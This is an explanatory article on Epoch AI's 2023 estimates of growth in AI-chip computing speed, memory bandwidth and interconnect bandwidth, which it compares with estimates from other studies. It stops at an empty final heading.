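# Epoch AI's data on memory and interconnect bandwidth in AI chips

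## Why bandwidth is compared with computing speed

*Trends in Machine Learning Hardware*, a November 2023 study by the research institute Epoch AI, examines the chips that developers use to train and run AI models. It covers the chips' computing speed and two kinds of bandwidth, the amount of data that can move along a route each second. Memory bandwidth is the peak rate at which data moves between a chip's processor and its main on-board memory. Interconnect bandwidth is the peak rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Epoch AI estimates that computing speed has doubled about every 2.3 years and memory bandwidth about every four years.

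The gap matters because a processor cannot work on data it has not received. A forecaster who extrapolates computing speed alone will tend to overstate what future chips can do, by an amount that depends on how much data the work needs. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) estimated the scale at which this constrains the training of large models. Assuming 2024 technology and a three-month training run, they calculated that moving data starts to leave the chips badly underused once a run exceeds about 1e28 operations (a one followed by 28 zeros), a hundred times the largest run at that date. Larger batches of training data, or wider and shallower models, could raise this limit. In *Inference economics of language models*, Erdil (2025) included memory and network bandwidth in a model of how cheaply and quickly companies can serve finished models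 to users.

### The route the data take

AI developers mostly use accelerators, which are chips that do many simple calculations in parallel. The common kinds are GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). Their speed is usually measured in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, where one operation is a single addition or multiplication. Epoch AI uses the peak speed from the manufacturer's specification sheet, and estimates that training typically reaches 20% to 70% of that peak.

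A chip has several peak speeds, one for each number format. FP32 stores a number in 32 bits, FP16 in 16 bits, and INT8 stores a whole number in 8 bits. Shorter numbers need less circuitry, so more operations fit on the same area of silicon. Since 2017 manufacturers have also added tensor cores, units that only multiply matrices (rectangular grids of numbers), the operation that makes up most of the arithmetic in an AI model. Together, shorter numbers and tensor cores raise the peak speed of NVIDIA's A100, a GPU from 2020, by a factor of 16. Epoch AI's chip database lists it at 1.9e13 FLOP/s in ordinary FP32 and 3.1e14 in FP16 on tensor cores ("tensor-FP16").

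The numbers start out in the accelerator's main memory. In data-centre chips this is usually HBM (high-bandwidth memory), which consists of stacks of memory chips inside the same package as the processor. Gaming cards use GDDR, which is cheaper but sits further away on the circuit board. HBM is fast mainly because so many wires connect it to the processor. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, count over a thousand for a single stack of the HBM3E generation, too many for an ordinary circuit board. The stacks also have to lie directly against the processor, and connections that leave the package take up two of its four edges, so a designer who wants more bandwidth soon runs short of edge space. On the way to the arithmetic units, data pass through caches, which are much faster than HBM but much smaller. The first version of the A100 has 40 gigabytes of HBM and 40 megabytes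 of shared cache.

Many models are too big for one accelerator, so data must also move between chips. PCIe (PCI Express), an industry standard, connects accelerators to the server's central processor and links accelerators to each other when they have no faster connection. NVIDIA's NVLink connects GPUs directly to each other, and Google's ICI does the same for TPUs. These proprietary links are much faster than PCIe. NVIDIA's A100 datasheet (2021) lists 600 gigabytes per second for NVLink and 64 for PCIe. A switch chip called NVSwitch connects all the GPUs in a server through their NVLinks, and NVIDIA (2020) markets the result as a single giant GPU.

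Beyond the server, data normally travel over an Ethernet or InfiniBand network, and the rate drops again. Engineers call a server a node, so Epoch AI's database has separate columns for "intranode" bandwidth, within a server, and "internode" bandwidth, between servers.

### Operations per byte

A slow link matters less when the hardware does more arithmetic on each byte it receives. A workload's arithmetic intensity is the number of operations it performs divided by the number of bytes it moves. The corresponding figure for the hardware is the compute-to-bandwidth ratio, which is peak FLOP/s divided by bytes per second. Both are in operations per byte, so they can be compared directly.

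NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* derives the rule by comparing two times. Moving the data takes (bytes ÷ bandwidth) seconds, and doing the arithmetic takes (operations ÷ peak speed) seconds. A GPU can do both at once, so the job takes as long as the slower of the two. The arithmetic is therefore the slower part only if the work's intensity (operations ÷ bytes) exceeds the chip's ratio (peak speed ÷ bandwidth). If the intensity is below the ratio, bandwidth limits the speed and some of the arithmetic units sit idle.

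Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, had put the same rule as a formula for the best speed a program can reach:

attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Two AMD processors illustrate the comparison. They shared a socket and therefore had the same peak memory bandwidth, but the newer one had slightly more than four times the peak computing speed. To reach peak speed, a program had to perform 4.4 operations per byte of memory traffic on the newer chip, up from 1.0 on the older one. A program that performed 1.0 or fewer ran no faster on the newer chip.

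Epoch AI's entry for the A100 shows how far apart the two quantities now lie. At 3.1e14 tensor-FP16 FLOP/s, the ratios are:

| Route | Bandwidth (bytes per second) | Operations per byte needed for full speed |
|---|---|---|
| On-board memory | 1.6e12 | about 194 |
| Other chips in the same server | 6.0e11 | about 517 |
| Other servers | 2.5e10 | about 12,400 |

The database gives the rate between servers in bits (2.0e11 per second), and dividing by eight gives bytes. The 6.0e11 figure for NVLink adds up traffic in both directions. For data moving only one way, the rate is half that, and the ratio becomes roughly 1,030. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists one direction, so it gives 450 gigabytes per second for NVIDIA's later H100, while Epoch AI's report gives 900. Rounding also changes the results slightly. NVIDIA's own 312 trillion FLOP/s and 1,555 gigabytes per second give 201 operations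 per byte for memory, rather than the 194 obtained from rounded figures. The later 80-gigabyte A100 has the same arithmetic speed but faster memory, which lowers the figure to 153.

The number format makes a much bigger difference than any of these. In ordinary FP32, the same A100 needs only about 12 operations per byte of memory traffic. A compute-to-bandwidth ratio, or a trend in one, is therefore ambiguous unless the format is stated.

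### A large multiplication and a single token

Multiplying two 8,192-by-8,192 matrices in FP16 requires about 1.1 trillion operations. The chip has to read both matrices and write the result, which moves roughly 400 megabytes. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* gives the intensity as 2,730 operations per byte, which is high because each number, once loaded, is used in thousands of multiplications. On the A100, the arithmetic would take about 3.5 milliseconds and the memory traffic about a quarter of a millisecond, so faster memory would not speed up this multiplication.

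If the second matrix is instead a single column of numbers, the chip must still read the whole first matrix, but it uses each entry only once, for one multiplication and one addition. At two bytes per entry, the intensity is just under 1. The A100 would finish the arithmetic in less than half a microsecond but need 84 microseconds to fetch the data, so it would run at about half a percent of its peak computing speed.

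Language models do both kinds of work. They handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model first processes all the tokens in a user's prompt together, multiplying matrices by matrices. It then produces the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes the first stage as often compute-bound and the second as memory-bound. Suppose a model has 10 billion weights (the numbers it learned in training) and stores them in FP16. They fill 20 gigabytes, five hundred times the A100's cache, so the chip has to fetch them from HBM again for every token. That takes 12.5 milliseconds, so a lone user can get at most 80 tokens per second, however fast the tensor cores are.

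In *AI and Memory Wall* (2024), Gholami, Yao and colleagues saw the effect when they timed models on an Intel processor with one request at a time. GPT-2, which generates text token by token, took far longer than BERT-Base, which processes all its tokens together, even though the two have largely the same configuration and need about the same number of operations.

Companies that serve models avoid much of this by batching, which means generating the next token for many users at once. The chip then reads the weights once for the whole batch, and in a 16-bit format the intensity is roughly equal to the number of tokens in the batch. The A100 would need a batch of about 200 tokens to reach full speed. Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind calculate 240 for one of Google's TPUs and close to 300 for the H100 in *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of *How To Scale Your Model*.

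Batching has a limit, though. For each conversation, the chip also keeps a KV cache, a store of intermediate results for all the earlier tokens. Patel and colleagues point out that the chip must read this cache too at every step. Each conversation has its own cache, so the amount of cache data to read grows in proportion to the batch size. With long conversations, generation can stay bandwidth-bound at any batch size.

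The same reasoning applies to the links between chips. If two A100s split the large multiplication above by the method in How To Scale Your Model, each computes half of every sum, then sends its partial results to the other. That comes to 4,096 operations for every byte sent. Inside a server, the chips need to do only about 1,030 operations per byte sent one way to avoid being slowed by the link. Between servers, they need 12,400, so the pair would run at about a third of their peak speed. This is why engineers try to keep the parts of a model that exchange the most data within one server. Ma and Patterson argue that latency (the delay before a message arrives) matters more than bandwidth for token-by-token generation, which sends small, frequent messages. Epoch AI's 2023 dataset does not cover latency.

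### The memory wall

Computer scientists were worried about memory bandwidth long before AI chips existed. Gholami and colleagues trace the concern to 1990, when John Ousterhout observed that bandwidth was falling behind processor speed. The term "memory wall" comes from Wulf and McKee's *Hitting the Memory Wall* (1995).

They started from the observation that processors and memory were both improving exponentially but at different rates, so the gap between them was also growing exponentially. They assumed annual improvements of 80% for processors and 7% for DRAM, the ordinary main memory of a computer. At those rates, the ratio between the two grows by 68% a year.

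To find out when this would limit program speed, they imagined a perfect cache, one that goes to main memory only for data the program has never used before, and assumed that this happens in 1% of accesses. A cache access takes one processor cycle, and a main memory access initially takes four. About one instruction in five refers to memory, so once the average access takes more than five cycles, memory alone determines how long a program runs, and a faster processor doesn't shorten that time. Their projected average was 1.52 cycles in 2000, 8.25 in 2005 and 98.8 in 2010.

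Wulf and McKee wrote that their forecast was "probably wrong too", since every earlier forecast of an end to computer progress had failed on some hidden assumption. TU Wien's *The Memory Wall Fallacy* argues that their fatal assumption was that a fixed 1% of memory accesses go to main memory. If programs go there less and less often, the average access time need not rise.

That is a good objection to the 1995 forecast, but it is much weaker for a chip that generates text, because the weights do not fit in the cache and the chip has to read them again at every step. The concern has also shifted somewhat, from the delay of each memory access to bandwidth. Wulf and McKee were concerned with how long one access takes. A GPU can hide much of that delay by switching to other work in the meantime, but it cannot hide a shortage of bytes per second. The part of their argument that still applies to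 AI chips is the comparison of two growth rates.

### Doubling times

Epoch AI expresses growth rates as doubling times, the number of years a quantity takes to double if it grows exponentially. The conversion is:

growth over n years = 2^(n / doubling time)

If computing speed doubles every 2.3 years and memory bandwidth doubles every four, then over a decade computing speed grows about 20-fold (2^(10/2.3)) and bandwidth grows a little under 6-fold (2^(10/4)). The compute-to-bandwidth ratio would then be about 3.6 times as high as at the start, and software would have to perform about 3.6 times as many operations on each byte to keep a new chip as busy as an old one.

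Dividing the number of years by the base-2 logarithm of the growth factor gives the doubling time. Ma and Patterson report that the 64-bit speed of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022 and their memory bandwidth 17-fold, which means doubling times of about 1.6 and 2.4 years. Both are much shorter than Epoch AI's, but speed also doubles faster than memory bandwidth in Epoch AI's data. Ma and Patterson compare two points in one manufacturer's line and use a number format that is seldom used in AI, whereas Epoch AI fits its trends to dozens of chips from several makers and measures speed in FP32.

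## The 2023 report: method and findings

Epoch AI drew its trends from two sets of chips. The smaller set holds 47 accelerators released between 2010 and 2023 that were commonly used in notable machine-learning experiments. Most are data-centre chips such as NVIDIA's H100 and Google's TPUs, but some are gaming cards. The larger set holds 1,948 GPUs from 2006 to 2021, few of which were commonly used to train AI models. Comparing the two shows whether AI chips have improved faster than GPUs in general.

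The larger collection builds on *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (Sun, Bohm Agostini and colleagues, 2019). Sun and colleagues recorded the specifications of 1,929 GPUs, all they could find that Intel, AMD or NVIDIA had released since the start of 2000. They took the data from the vendors' websites and two hardware databases, TechPowerUp and WikiChip.

Sun and colleagues calculated peak speeds at a chip's base clock, the rate it can keep up continuously, whereas NVIDIA's documents use the higher boost clock. For the A100 these are 1,095 and 1,410 megahertz, so NVIDIA's method gives a peak more than a quarter higher. Sun and colleagues also counted only one chip on boards that carry several, such as NVIDIA's Tesla K80. However, the smaller collection lists the K80's chip area as 1,122 square millimetres, which must cover both of its chips because chipmaking machines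 can print at most 858 in one piece. If Epoch AI kept the 2019 conventions for the larger collection, speeds in the two sets are not strictly comparable. Growth rates are less affected, because a constant percentage error doesn't change them.

### From datasheets to doubling times

The peak speed on a datasheet is usually the number of processing cores, times the clock rate, times the operations each core can do per cycle. The A100 has 432 tensor cores, each capable of 512 FP16 operations per cycle. At 1.41 billion cycles per second, that makes 312 trillion FLOP/s. Peak memory bandwidth is calculated in a similar way. The A100's memory connection is 5,120 bits (640 bytes) wide and runs at 1.215 billion cycles per second with two transfers per cycle, which gives 1,555 gigabytes per second. Both calculations assume that every core and wire is always in use.

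Epoch AI fitted exponential curves to these figures by release date. On a logarithmic scale, the curve for FP32 speed is a straight line that rises by 0.13 powers of ten a year, which means speed doubles every 2.3 years. The fit uses all the chips in the sample, so it describes how a typical chip improved. The best chip of each year may have improved at a different rate.

Epoch AI then used bootstrapping to estimate how much each result depends on the particular chips in the sample. Bootstrapping draws chips from the sample at random to make a new sample of the same size, in which some chips can appear more than once and others not at all, and then fits the trend again. Epoch AI did this 1,000 times and published the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the results. A wide range means that a few chips have a large influence. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because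 the method treats every chip as independent evidence, while chips of one generation often share a design and a type of memory.

### Computing speed against memory

The table gives the results in years. The ranges are in brackets, and "NA" marks quantities for which Epoch AI published no growth rate.

| Quantity | AI chips with data | Time to double, AI chips | Time to grow tenfold, AI chips | Time to double, general GPUs |
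|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 speed | 45 | 2.3 [2.1; 2.6] | 7.7 [6.9; 8.6] | 2.3 |
| Memory capacity | 47 | 4 [3; 6] | 13 [10; 19] | 3.04 |
| Memory bandwidth | 47 | 4 [3; 5] | 14 [11; 17] | 3.64 |
| Interconnect bandwidth | 45 | NA | NA | NA |
| Tensor-FP16 speed | 8 | NA | NA | NA |

Epoch AI's summary puts the doubling time of memory bandwidth at 4.1 years, a less rounded version of the 4 in the table.

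The ranges of plausible doubling times for computing speed and memory bandwidth do not overlap, since the longest for speed is 2.6 years and the shortest for bandwidth is 3 years. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) use the same test in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* and call it conservative, because two rates can differ significantly even when their ranges overlap slightly. The gap in this sample is therefore unlikely to be an accident of which chips were included.

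How fast the gap widens follows from the two doubling times. Speed goes through 1/2.3 doublings a year and bandwidth through 1/4.1, so their ratio goes through the difference:

1/2.3 − 1/4.1 = 0.435 − 0.244 = 0.191 doublings per year

The compute-to-bandwidth ratio therefore doubles about every 5.2 years. This figure is much less certain than the compute and bandwidth figures it comes from, because it depends on a fairly small difference between them. Pairing the slow end of one range with the fast end of the other gives 3.5 to 12 years. That overstates the uncertainty, since both extremes are unlikely to occur together, but the decimal in 5.2 is still unreliable.

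General GPUs show the same pattern. Their FP32 speed doubled at the same rate as that of AI chips, and their memory bandwidth doubled slightly faster, every 3.64 years, so the ratio of speed to bandwidth took a little over six years to double. The difference in bandwidth growth is too small to mean much, because the GPU figure is well within the range for AI chips. AI chips differ mainly in having more memory and bandwidth than the median GPU of their time, and Epoch AI found them consistently among the fastest hardware available.

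### The missing interconnect rate

The interconnect row has data for 45 chips, as many as the FP32 row, and its highest value is the H100's 900 gigabytes per second. It lists "NA" instead of a growth rate because, according to a footnote, there was too little data for a reliable estimate.

That explanation is easy to accept for tensor-FP16, with eight chips, but 45 chips were enough for FP32. The problem with the 45 interconnect values is probably that many are identical and the rest come from different technologies. All cards with the same PCIe version and width have the same peak bandwidth, and the remaining chips use NVLink or ICI. Epoch AI also recorded only the fastest link on each chip, so a single curve through all 45 would partly measure how many chips in each year's sample had a proprietary link.

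Epoch AI nevertheless concluded that interconnect bandwidth, like memory capacity and memory bandwidth, grows more slowly than computing speed. As evidence, it cited the PCIe bandwidth of the AI chips, which rose only from 32 gigabytes per second in 2011 to 128 in 2023, and the H100's NVLink, which is seven times as fast as PCIe 5.0.

The PCIe figures amount to two doublings in twelve years, or one every six years. That is far slower than the growth in computing speed, but the result depends heavily on the dates, because PCIe bandwidth increases only with each new version of the standard. According to HotHardware's *PCI Express 4.0 Specs Released Doubling Bi-Directional Bandwidth To 64GB/s*, the versions of 2003, 2006, 2010 and 2017 reached 8, 16, 32 and 64 gigabytes per second, counting both directions. The period from 2011 to 2023 includes the unusual seven-year wait for version 4.0. A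 chip that still had version 2.0 in 2011 would start the series at 16 gigabytes per second, and the doubling time would drop to four years.

Over a longer period, the PCIe standard has moved faster. Das Sharma (2023), in *PCIe 7.0 Specification*, gives its normal pace as one doubling every three years. Version 7.0 came out in June 2025 and allows 512 gigabytes per second, as Converge Digest reported. Bandwidth therefore doubled six times from 2003 to 2025, or once every 3.7 years. Chips arrive later than the specifications they use, so this rate can't simply replace the six-year figure, but it suggests that the six-year figure is too pessimistic as a forecast. Epoch AI noted that an industry consortium sets the pace of PCIe and may be slow to respond to the market.

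The NVLink comparison covers a single point in time, so it gives no growth rate. Combined with the PCIe figures, it weakens the conclusion. Epoch AI recorded the fastest link on each chip, so its series runs from 32 gigabytes per second in 2011 to 900 for the H100. That 28-fold increase amounts to a doubling every 2.3 to 2.5 years, depending on whether the H100 is dated to 2022 or 2023. FP32 performance in the same study doubled every 2.3 years, so on these numbers the fastest links have roughly kept up with it.

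Whether that near-tie is meaningful depends on what happened to computing speed between the same dates. In its current database, Epoch AI dates NVIDIA's Tesla C2050 to July 2011 and the H100 to September 2022. Comparing the two chips gives:

| What is compared | 2011 | H100 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe only | 32 GB/s | 128 GB/s | 4-fold |
| Fastest link | 32 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 28-fold |
| FP32 speed | 1.0e12 FLOP/s | 6.7e13 FLOP/s | 67-fold |
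| FP32 in 2011, tensor-FP16 on the H100 | 1.0e12 FLOP/s | 9.9e14 FLOP/s | 990-fold |

Existing links and processors got better, and manufacturers also switched from PCIe to NVLink for links and from ordinary FP32 to tensor cores for processors. Link bandwidth grew 4-fold and processor speed 67-fold without these switches, or 28-fold and 990-fold with them, so links fell far behind either way. Links come close to keeping up only if one counts NVLink and ignores tensor cores, as when the fastest links are compared with the FP32 trend.

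The conclusion is probably right for flagship chips, but the study does not establish it. My table uses only two chips, and a different starting chip changes the numbers. For example, the increase in FP32 speed is 42-fold instead of 67-fold if the table starts with the GeForce GTX 580 of November 2010. It is also unsafe to extrapolate the 28-fold increase, because a factor of seven came from a change of technology that manufacturers can make only once.

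The figures also leave out much of the traffic in a large training run. An NVIDIA DGX H100 server connects only eight GPUs at the full 900 gigabytes per second, but Google trained its PaLM language model on 6,144 chips. Traffic between servers usually passes through PCIe to a slower network, for which Epoch AI published no trend in 2023.

### The choice of FP32

Epoch AI used FP32 as its main measure of speed because the format has a long history. Nearly every chip in the sample has an FP32 figure, while only eight have one for tensor-FP16. However, FP32 figures don't reflect the largest single improvement of the period.

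Epoch AI measured that improvement by dividing each chip's speed in a newer format by its own FP32 speed:

| Format on tensor cores | Average speed-up over FP32 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| TF32 (for work in FP32; multiplies with 19 bits) | about 5 | about 7 |
| FP16 | about 8 | about 15 |
| INT8 | about 13 | about 30 |
| INT4 | about 18 | not given |

An eightfold speed-up equals three doublings, which would take nearly seven years at the FP32 rate. The averages come from few chips and exclude those on which the shorter format was no faster. Epoch AI called its estimate for FP16 very speculative, and its summary rounds the figure up to 10.

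Ranking chips by FP32 performance can put them in the wrong order. NVIDIA's L40 is the fastest chip in the sample by this measure, at about 9e13 FLOP/s, ahead of the H100 at 6.7e13. But in tensor-FP16, which is closer to what developers use for training, the H100 is more than five times as fast as the L40.

Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that a fair trend should use the speed of a chip's tensor cores or its ordinary cores, whichever is faster, because the two compete for space and a manufacturer can give up some of one to get more of the other. They applied this method to 102 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025 and found that speed in 32-bit formats (including TF32) doubled every 1.67 years and memory bandwidth every 3.41 years. The ratio of speed to memory bandwidth grew 23.5% a year, doubling every 3.3 years instead of 5.2.

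This better describes what buyers of AI chips got. Its weakness as a basis for forecasts is that it spreads a one-time jump over the whole period as if it were steady growth. Del Sozzo and colleagues make a similar criticism of NVIDIA's "Huang's law", which counts gains from shorter number formats even though formats can't keep getting shorter. The introduction of tensor cores also happens only once per format. Epoch AI's separate figures show the jump, but a reader who takes only the 2.3 years from them will underestimate how far speed has already pulled ahead.

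With FP16, the demand on memory rises by less than the speed-up, because FP16 numbers are half as long as FP32 numbers and the same memory bandwidth delivers twice as many of them per second. If tensor-FP16 makes a chip eight times as fast, the chip must do only four times as many operations on each number it receives. TF32 numbers take up as much memory as FP32 numbers, so TF32's fivefold speed-up increases the demand on memory fivefold.

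### Which chips are in the sample

The sample contains 47 chips over thirteen years, fewer than four a year, and they serve different markets. A gaming card with GDDR memory counts as much in the fit as an H100, although the H100 is far more important for large training runs. A change in the mix of chips can therefore look like a change in technology. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise the sample for giving seldom-used devices the same weight as the dominant ones.

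Epoch AI's data show that memory bandwidth depends heavily on the type of memory. NVIDIA introduced HBM in its data-centre GPUs in 2016, with the P100. One version had 732 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, more than twice the best of the previous generation, which used GDDR. Since then, bandwidth has grown about 27% a year for HBM chips, roughly 14 percentage points more than for GDDR chips. A sample with more HBM chips in its later years will therefore show faster growth than one that keeps adding GDDR gaming cards.

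The choice between typical and top chips has a similar effect. Memory bandwidth doubled every 3.41 years among all of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, which is within Epoch AI's range, but every 2.68 years among the fastest GPU of each year, which is outside it. The bootstrap could not have detected this difference because it resamples the chips already in the sample. The ratio of speed to bandwidth depends less on which chips are chosen. In the data of Del Sozzo and colleagues, it doubled every 3.3 years for all GPUs and every 3.5 years for the top ones, because speed and bandwidth both grew faster among the top chips.

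In plain FP32, however, the gap is less clear for data-centre chips than Epoch AI's trends suggest. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the ratio of 32-bit speed to memory bandwidth had levelled off before tensor cores took over this kind of work. HBM had greatly increased memory bandwidth, and the speed of the ordinary cores was no longer growing faster. Much of the later widening in the chips that matter most in AI therefore came from tensor cores, which Epoch AI's FP32 trend excludes.

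Finally, all these trends use peak figures. Epoch AI cites estimates that common supercomputer programs reach only 5% to 20% of peak speed, well below the usual share in AI training. Memory bandwidth also falls short of its peak, especially when a program reads from scattered addresses and has to wait for each piece of data. The dataset has no latency figures, so it can't be used to estimate that loss. Peak speed and useful speed follow the same trend only if programs keep reaching the same share of the peak, which becomes harder as the compute-to-bandwidth ratio rises.

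## How Gholami and colleagues' estimates compare

In *AI and Memory Wall*, Gholami and colleagues find a much wider gap between computing speed and memory bandwidth than Epoch AI does. They estimate that over 20 years the peak speed of server hardware rose 60,000-fold (3.0-fold every two years), memory bandwidth 100-fold (1.6-fold every two years) and interconnect bandwidth 30-fold (1.4-fold every two years).

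They obtained each rate by linear regression on a set of points in a graph. For computing speed, the points are individual processors. The earliest are CPUs (the MIPS R10000 and Intel's Pentium II Xeon and Itanium 2), and the later ones include NVIDIA's GTX 580, A100 and H100 and two of Google's TPUs. For bandwidth, the points are generations of a technology. The memory line runs from GDDR3 to HBM2E, and the interconnect line covers PCIe versions 1.0a to 5.0 and two versions of NVLink.

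The graph shows speeds as multiples of the speed of the R10000 processor. In 1998, researchers reported how much computing it took to train LeNet-5, an early neural network, on this processor. Including the R10000 as a data point affects the growth rate, but using its speed as the unit does not, because dividing every speed by the same number shifts the line without changing its slope.

The 20-year totals match the two-year rates compounded ten times, so they are not a separate check on those rates. They are also sensitive to rounding, since computing speed would grow 50,000-fold over 20 years at 2.95 times every two years and 70,000-fold at 3.05 times. Gholami and colleagues publish no uncertainty ranges.

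Gholami and colleagues published an earlier version of the work as a blog post in March 2021, according to their data repository. The computing line must have changed since then, because the 2024 version includes the H100, which NVIDIA released in 2022.

### The two sets of figures in the same units

Growth of 3.0-fold every two years is a doubling time of 2 / log2(3.0), or about 1.3 years. The table's other doubling times use the same formula, and its ratios are calculated from the unrounded results.

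| Quantity | Source | Growth per two years | Doubling time (years) | Growth over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing speed | Gholami and colleagues | 3.0-fold | 1.3 | 59,000-fold |
| Computing speed | Epoch AI | 1.8-fold | 2.3 | 415-fold |
| Memory bandwidth | Gholami and colleagues | 1.6-fold | 2.9 | 110-fold |
| Memory bandwidth | Epoch AI | 1.4-fold | 4.1 | 29-fold |
| Interconnect bandwidth | Gholami and colleagues | 1.4-fold | 4.1 | 29-fold |
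| Interconnect bandwidth | Epoch AI | none given | none given | none given |
| Speed ÷ memory bandwidth | Gholami and colleagues | 1.9-fold | 2.2 | 540-fold |
| Speed ÷ memory bandwidth | Epoch AI | 1.3-fold | 5.2 | 14-fold |

Epoch AI's sample of AI chips covers only 13 years, so its 20-year figures are extrapolations, included for comparison.

Gholami and colleagues give a growth rate for interconnect bandwidth that happens to equal Epoch AI's rate for memory bandwidth. A quoted rate of "1.4-fold every two years" or "doubling every 4.1 years" is therefore ambiguous without its source and the kind of bandwidth.

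Epoch AI and Gholami and colleagues both find that memory bandwidth lags behind computing speed, but their estimates of how fast the gap widens differ greatly. After 20 years of growth at Epoch AI's rates, a chip would have to do 14 times as many operations per byte to stay fully busy, compared with 540 times as many at Gholami and colleagues' rates.

### Why the computing rates differ

Most of the disagreement comes from computing speed, which grows about 140 times as much over 20 years in one source as in the other. Neither source explains the difference, so the explanation below is inferred.

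Number formats are probably the largest cause of the difference. Epoch AI fitted its trend to FP32 speeds and reported the gains from tensor cores separately. Gholami and colleagues do not say which format each of their points uses, and their data repository covers AI models but not hardware. However, they write that the switch from FP32 to FP16 increased computing capability more than tenfold, which suggests that their trend includes the switch.

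The H100 is about 15 times as fast in tensor-FP16 as in FP32. If the format switch accounts for a factor of 15, the choice of chips, the CPUs at the start and the longer period together account for the remaining factor of between 9 and 10. This split is rough because a regression line need not pass through its last point, so a late jump can change the fitted growth by more or less than its own size.

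*Tearing Down the Memory Wall* (2020) compares two NVIDIA GPUs, the P100 at 10.6 trillion FLOP/s in FP32 and the A100 at 312 trillion in FP16. That is an increase of almost 30-fold in four years, while memory bandwidth rose 2.1-fold. In FP32, however, the A100 is only about 1.8 times as fast as the P100. The ratio of speed to memory bandwidth therefore rose 14-fold if the A100 is measured in FP16, but fell slightly if both GPUs are measured in FP32.

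Del Sozzo and colleagues make it possible to check the reconstruction, because they fitted trends to both a broad and a narrow sample of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs. Their FP16 series uses FP32 speeds for chips released before 2016, which had no FP16 hardware, and tensor-core speeds once those are available. It therefore includes the whole jump. Extending each trend to 20 years gives:

| Trend | Growth in speed over 20 years | Increase over the row above |
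|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: AI chips of several makers, FP32 | 415-fold | |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues: all NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, FP16 | about 16,000-fold | 39 times |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues: fastest GPU of each year, FP16 | about 35,000-fold | 2.2 times |
| Gholami and colleagues: selected processors | 59,000-fold | 1.7 times |

The first step changes the format and also removes gaming cards and other makers' chips. If the format accounts for a factor of 15 out of the 39, removing those chips accounts for about 2.6. Moving from typical to top chips adds another factor of 2.2. That leaves a factor of only 1.7 for everything else, including the early CPUs. Del Sozzo and colleagues' data start in 2007 and include no CPUs, yet the speed of their top GPUs doubles every 1.32 years, almost as fast as in *AI and Memory Wall*. Starting from CPUs therefore probably matters little, though it looks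 like the oddest feature of that paper's method.

Measuring in 16 bits does not by itself produce the faster rate. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman reports from Epoch AI's data that 16-bit speed grew 36% a year, about the same as FP32 speed. He treats the gains from tensor cores and specialised formats as additional to that growth. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate 62% a year for FP16, and attribute the difference from Rahman's figure to his counting those gains separately and to Epoch AI's wider mix of devices.

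### Memory and interconnect

For memory bandwidth, the two sources' estimates differ by less than a factor of four over 20 years. Gholami and colleagues follow the leading memory technologies and include each generation once in their fit, so their line moves from GDDR to the much faster HBM. Epoch AI fits a line through whole chips, and a recent gaming card with GDDR lowers the later end of that line.

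Del Sozzo and colleagues' data support this explanation. In their data, the doubling time is 3.41 years for a typical data-centre GPU and 2.68 years for a top one, and Gholami and colleagues' estimate of 2.9 years lies between the two.

Outside AI, McCalpin (2021) estimates in *Memory Bandwidth and System Balance in HPC Systems* that the memory bandwidth of supercomputers grows about 23% a year, doubling every 3.3 years. He attributes the slow pace partly to the pins that connect a processor to its memory, because their speed improves slowly and adding more costs money. Memory makers have also concentrated on capacity, and the time a memory cell needs for one cycle has hardly changed in 20 years.

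McCalpin estimates that peak processor speed grows 50% to 60% a year, so the ratio of speed to memory bandwidth doubles every 2.6 to 3.5 years. That is closer to Gholami and colleagues' estimate than to Epoch AI's. Supercomputers traditionally use 64-bit arithmetic, so shorter number formats are not the only possible cause of a fast-growing gap between speed and bandwidth. The processors McCalpin studied also gained speed from additional cores and from instructions that handle more numbers at once.

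Among AI chips and GPUs, though, the estimates line up fairly well by format:

| Source and chips | Format | Years for speed ÷ memory bandwidth to double |
|---|---|---|
| Gholami and colleagues, selected processors | not stated | 2.2 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, fastest GPU of each year | FP32, then FP16 | 2.6 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, fastest GPU of each year | FP32, then TF32 | 3.5 |
| Ma and Patterson, NVIDIA GPUs, 2012 to 2022 | FP64 | 4.5 |
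| Epoch AI, AI chips of several makers | FP32 | 5.2 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, fastest GPU of each year | FP64 | 9.8 |

The two FP64 rows differ by more than a factor of two, so the estimates still depend heavily on which chips and years are included. NVIDIA has also given FP64 lower priority in its newest chips, which slows the growth in the last row.

Gholami and colleagues' growth rate for interconnect bandwidth needs more caution than their rate for memory bandwidth. They fit a single line to PCIe and the much faster NVLink, so its slope depends on which versions of each link the graph includes. Epoch AI's data has the same problem because it also mixes different links.

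McCalpin's estimate that supercomputer interconnect bandwidth grows about 20% a year, doubling every 3.8 years, gives the result some independent support. Connection speed again limits the growth. Designers could make each link wider, but a switch chip has room for a limited number of pins, so wider links would leave it with fewer ports.

*Lattice QCD and the Computational Frontier* (2022), a paper on the computers that physicists use to simulate quarks, reports that over 20 years the ratio of computing speed to bandwidth rose from around one to around ten for memory, and from around one to around a thousand for the network. Gholami and colleagues' rates imply a 2,000-fold change for interconnect, which is of the same order as the paper's network figure. For memory, their rates imply a 540-fold change, while the paper's tenfold change is much closer to Epoch AI's 14-fold. The paper's figures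 are only orders of magnitude, and they describe whole servers, whose speed rose partly because builders added accelerators.

### Which estimate to use

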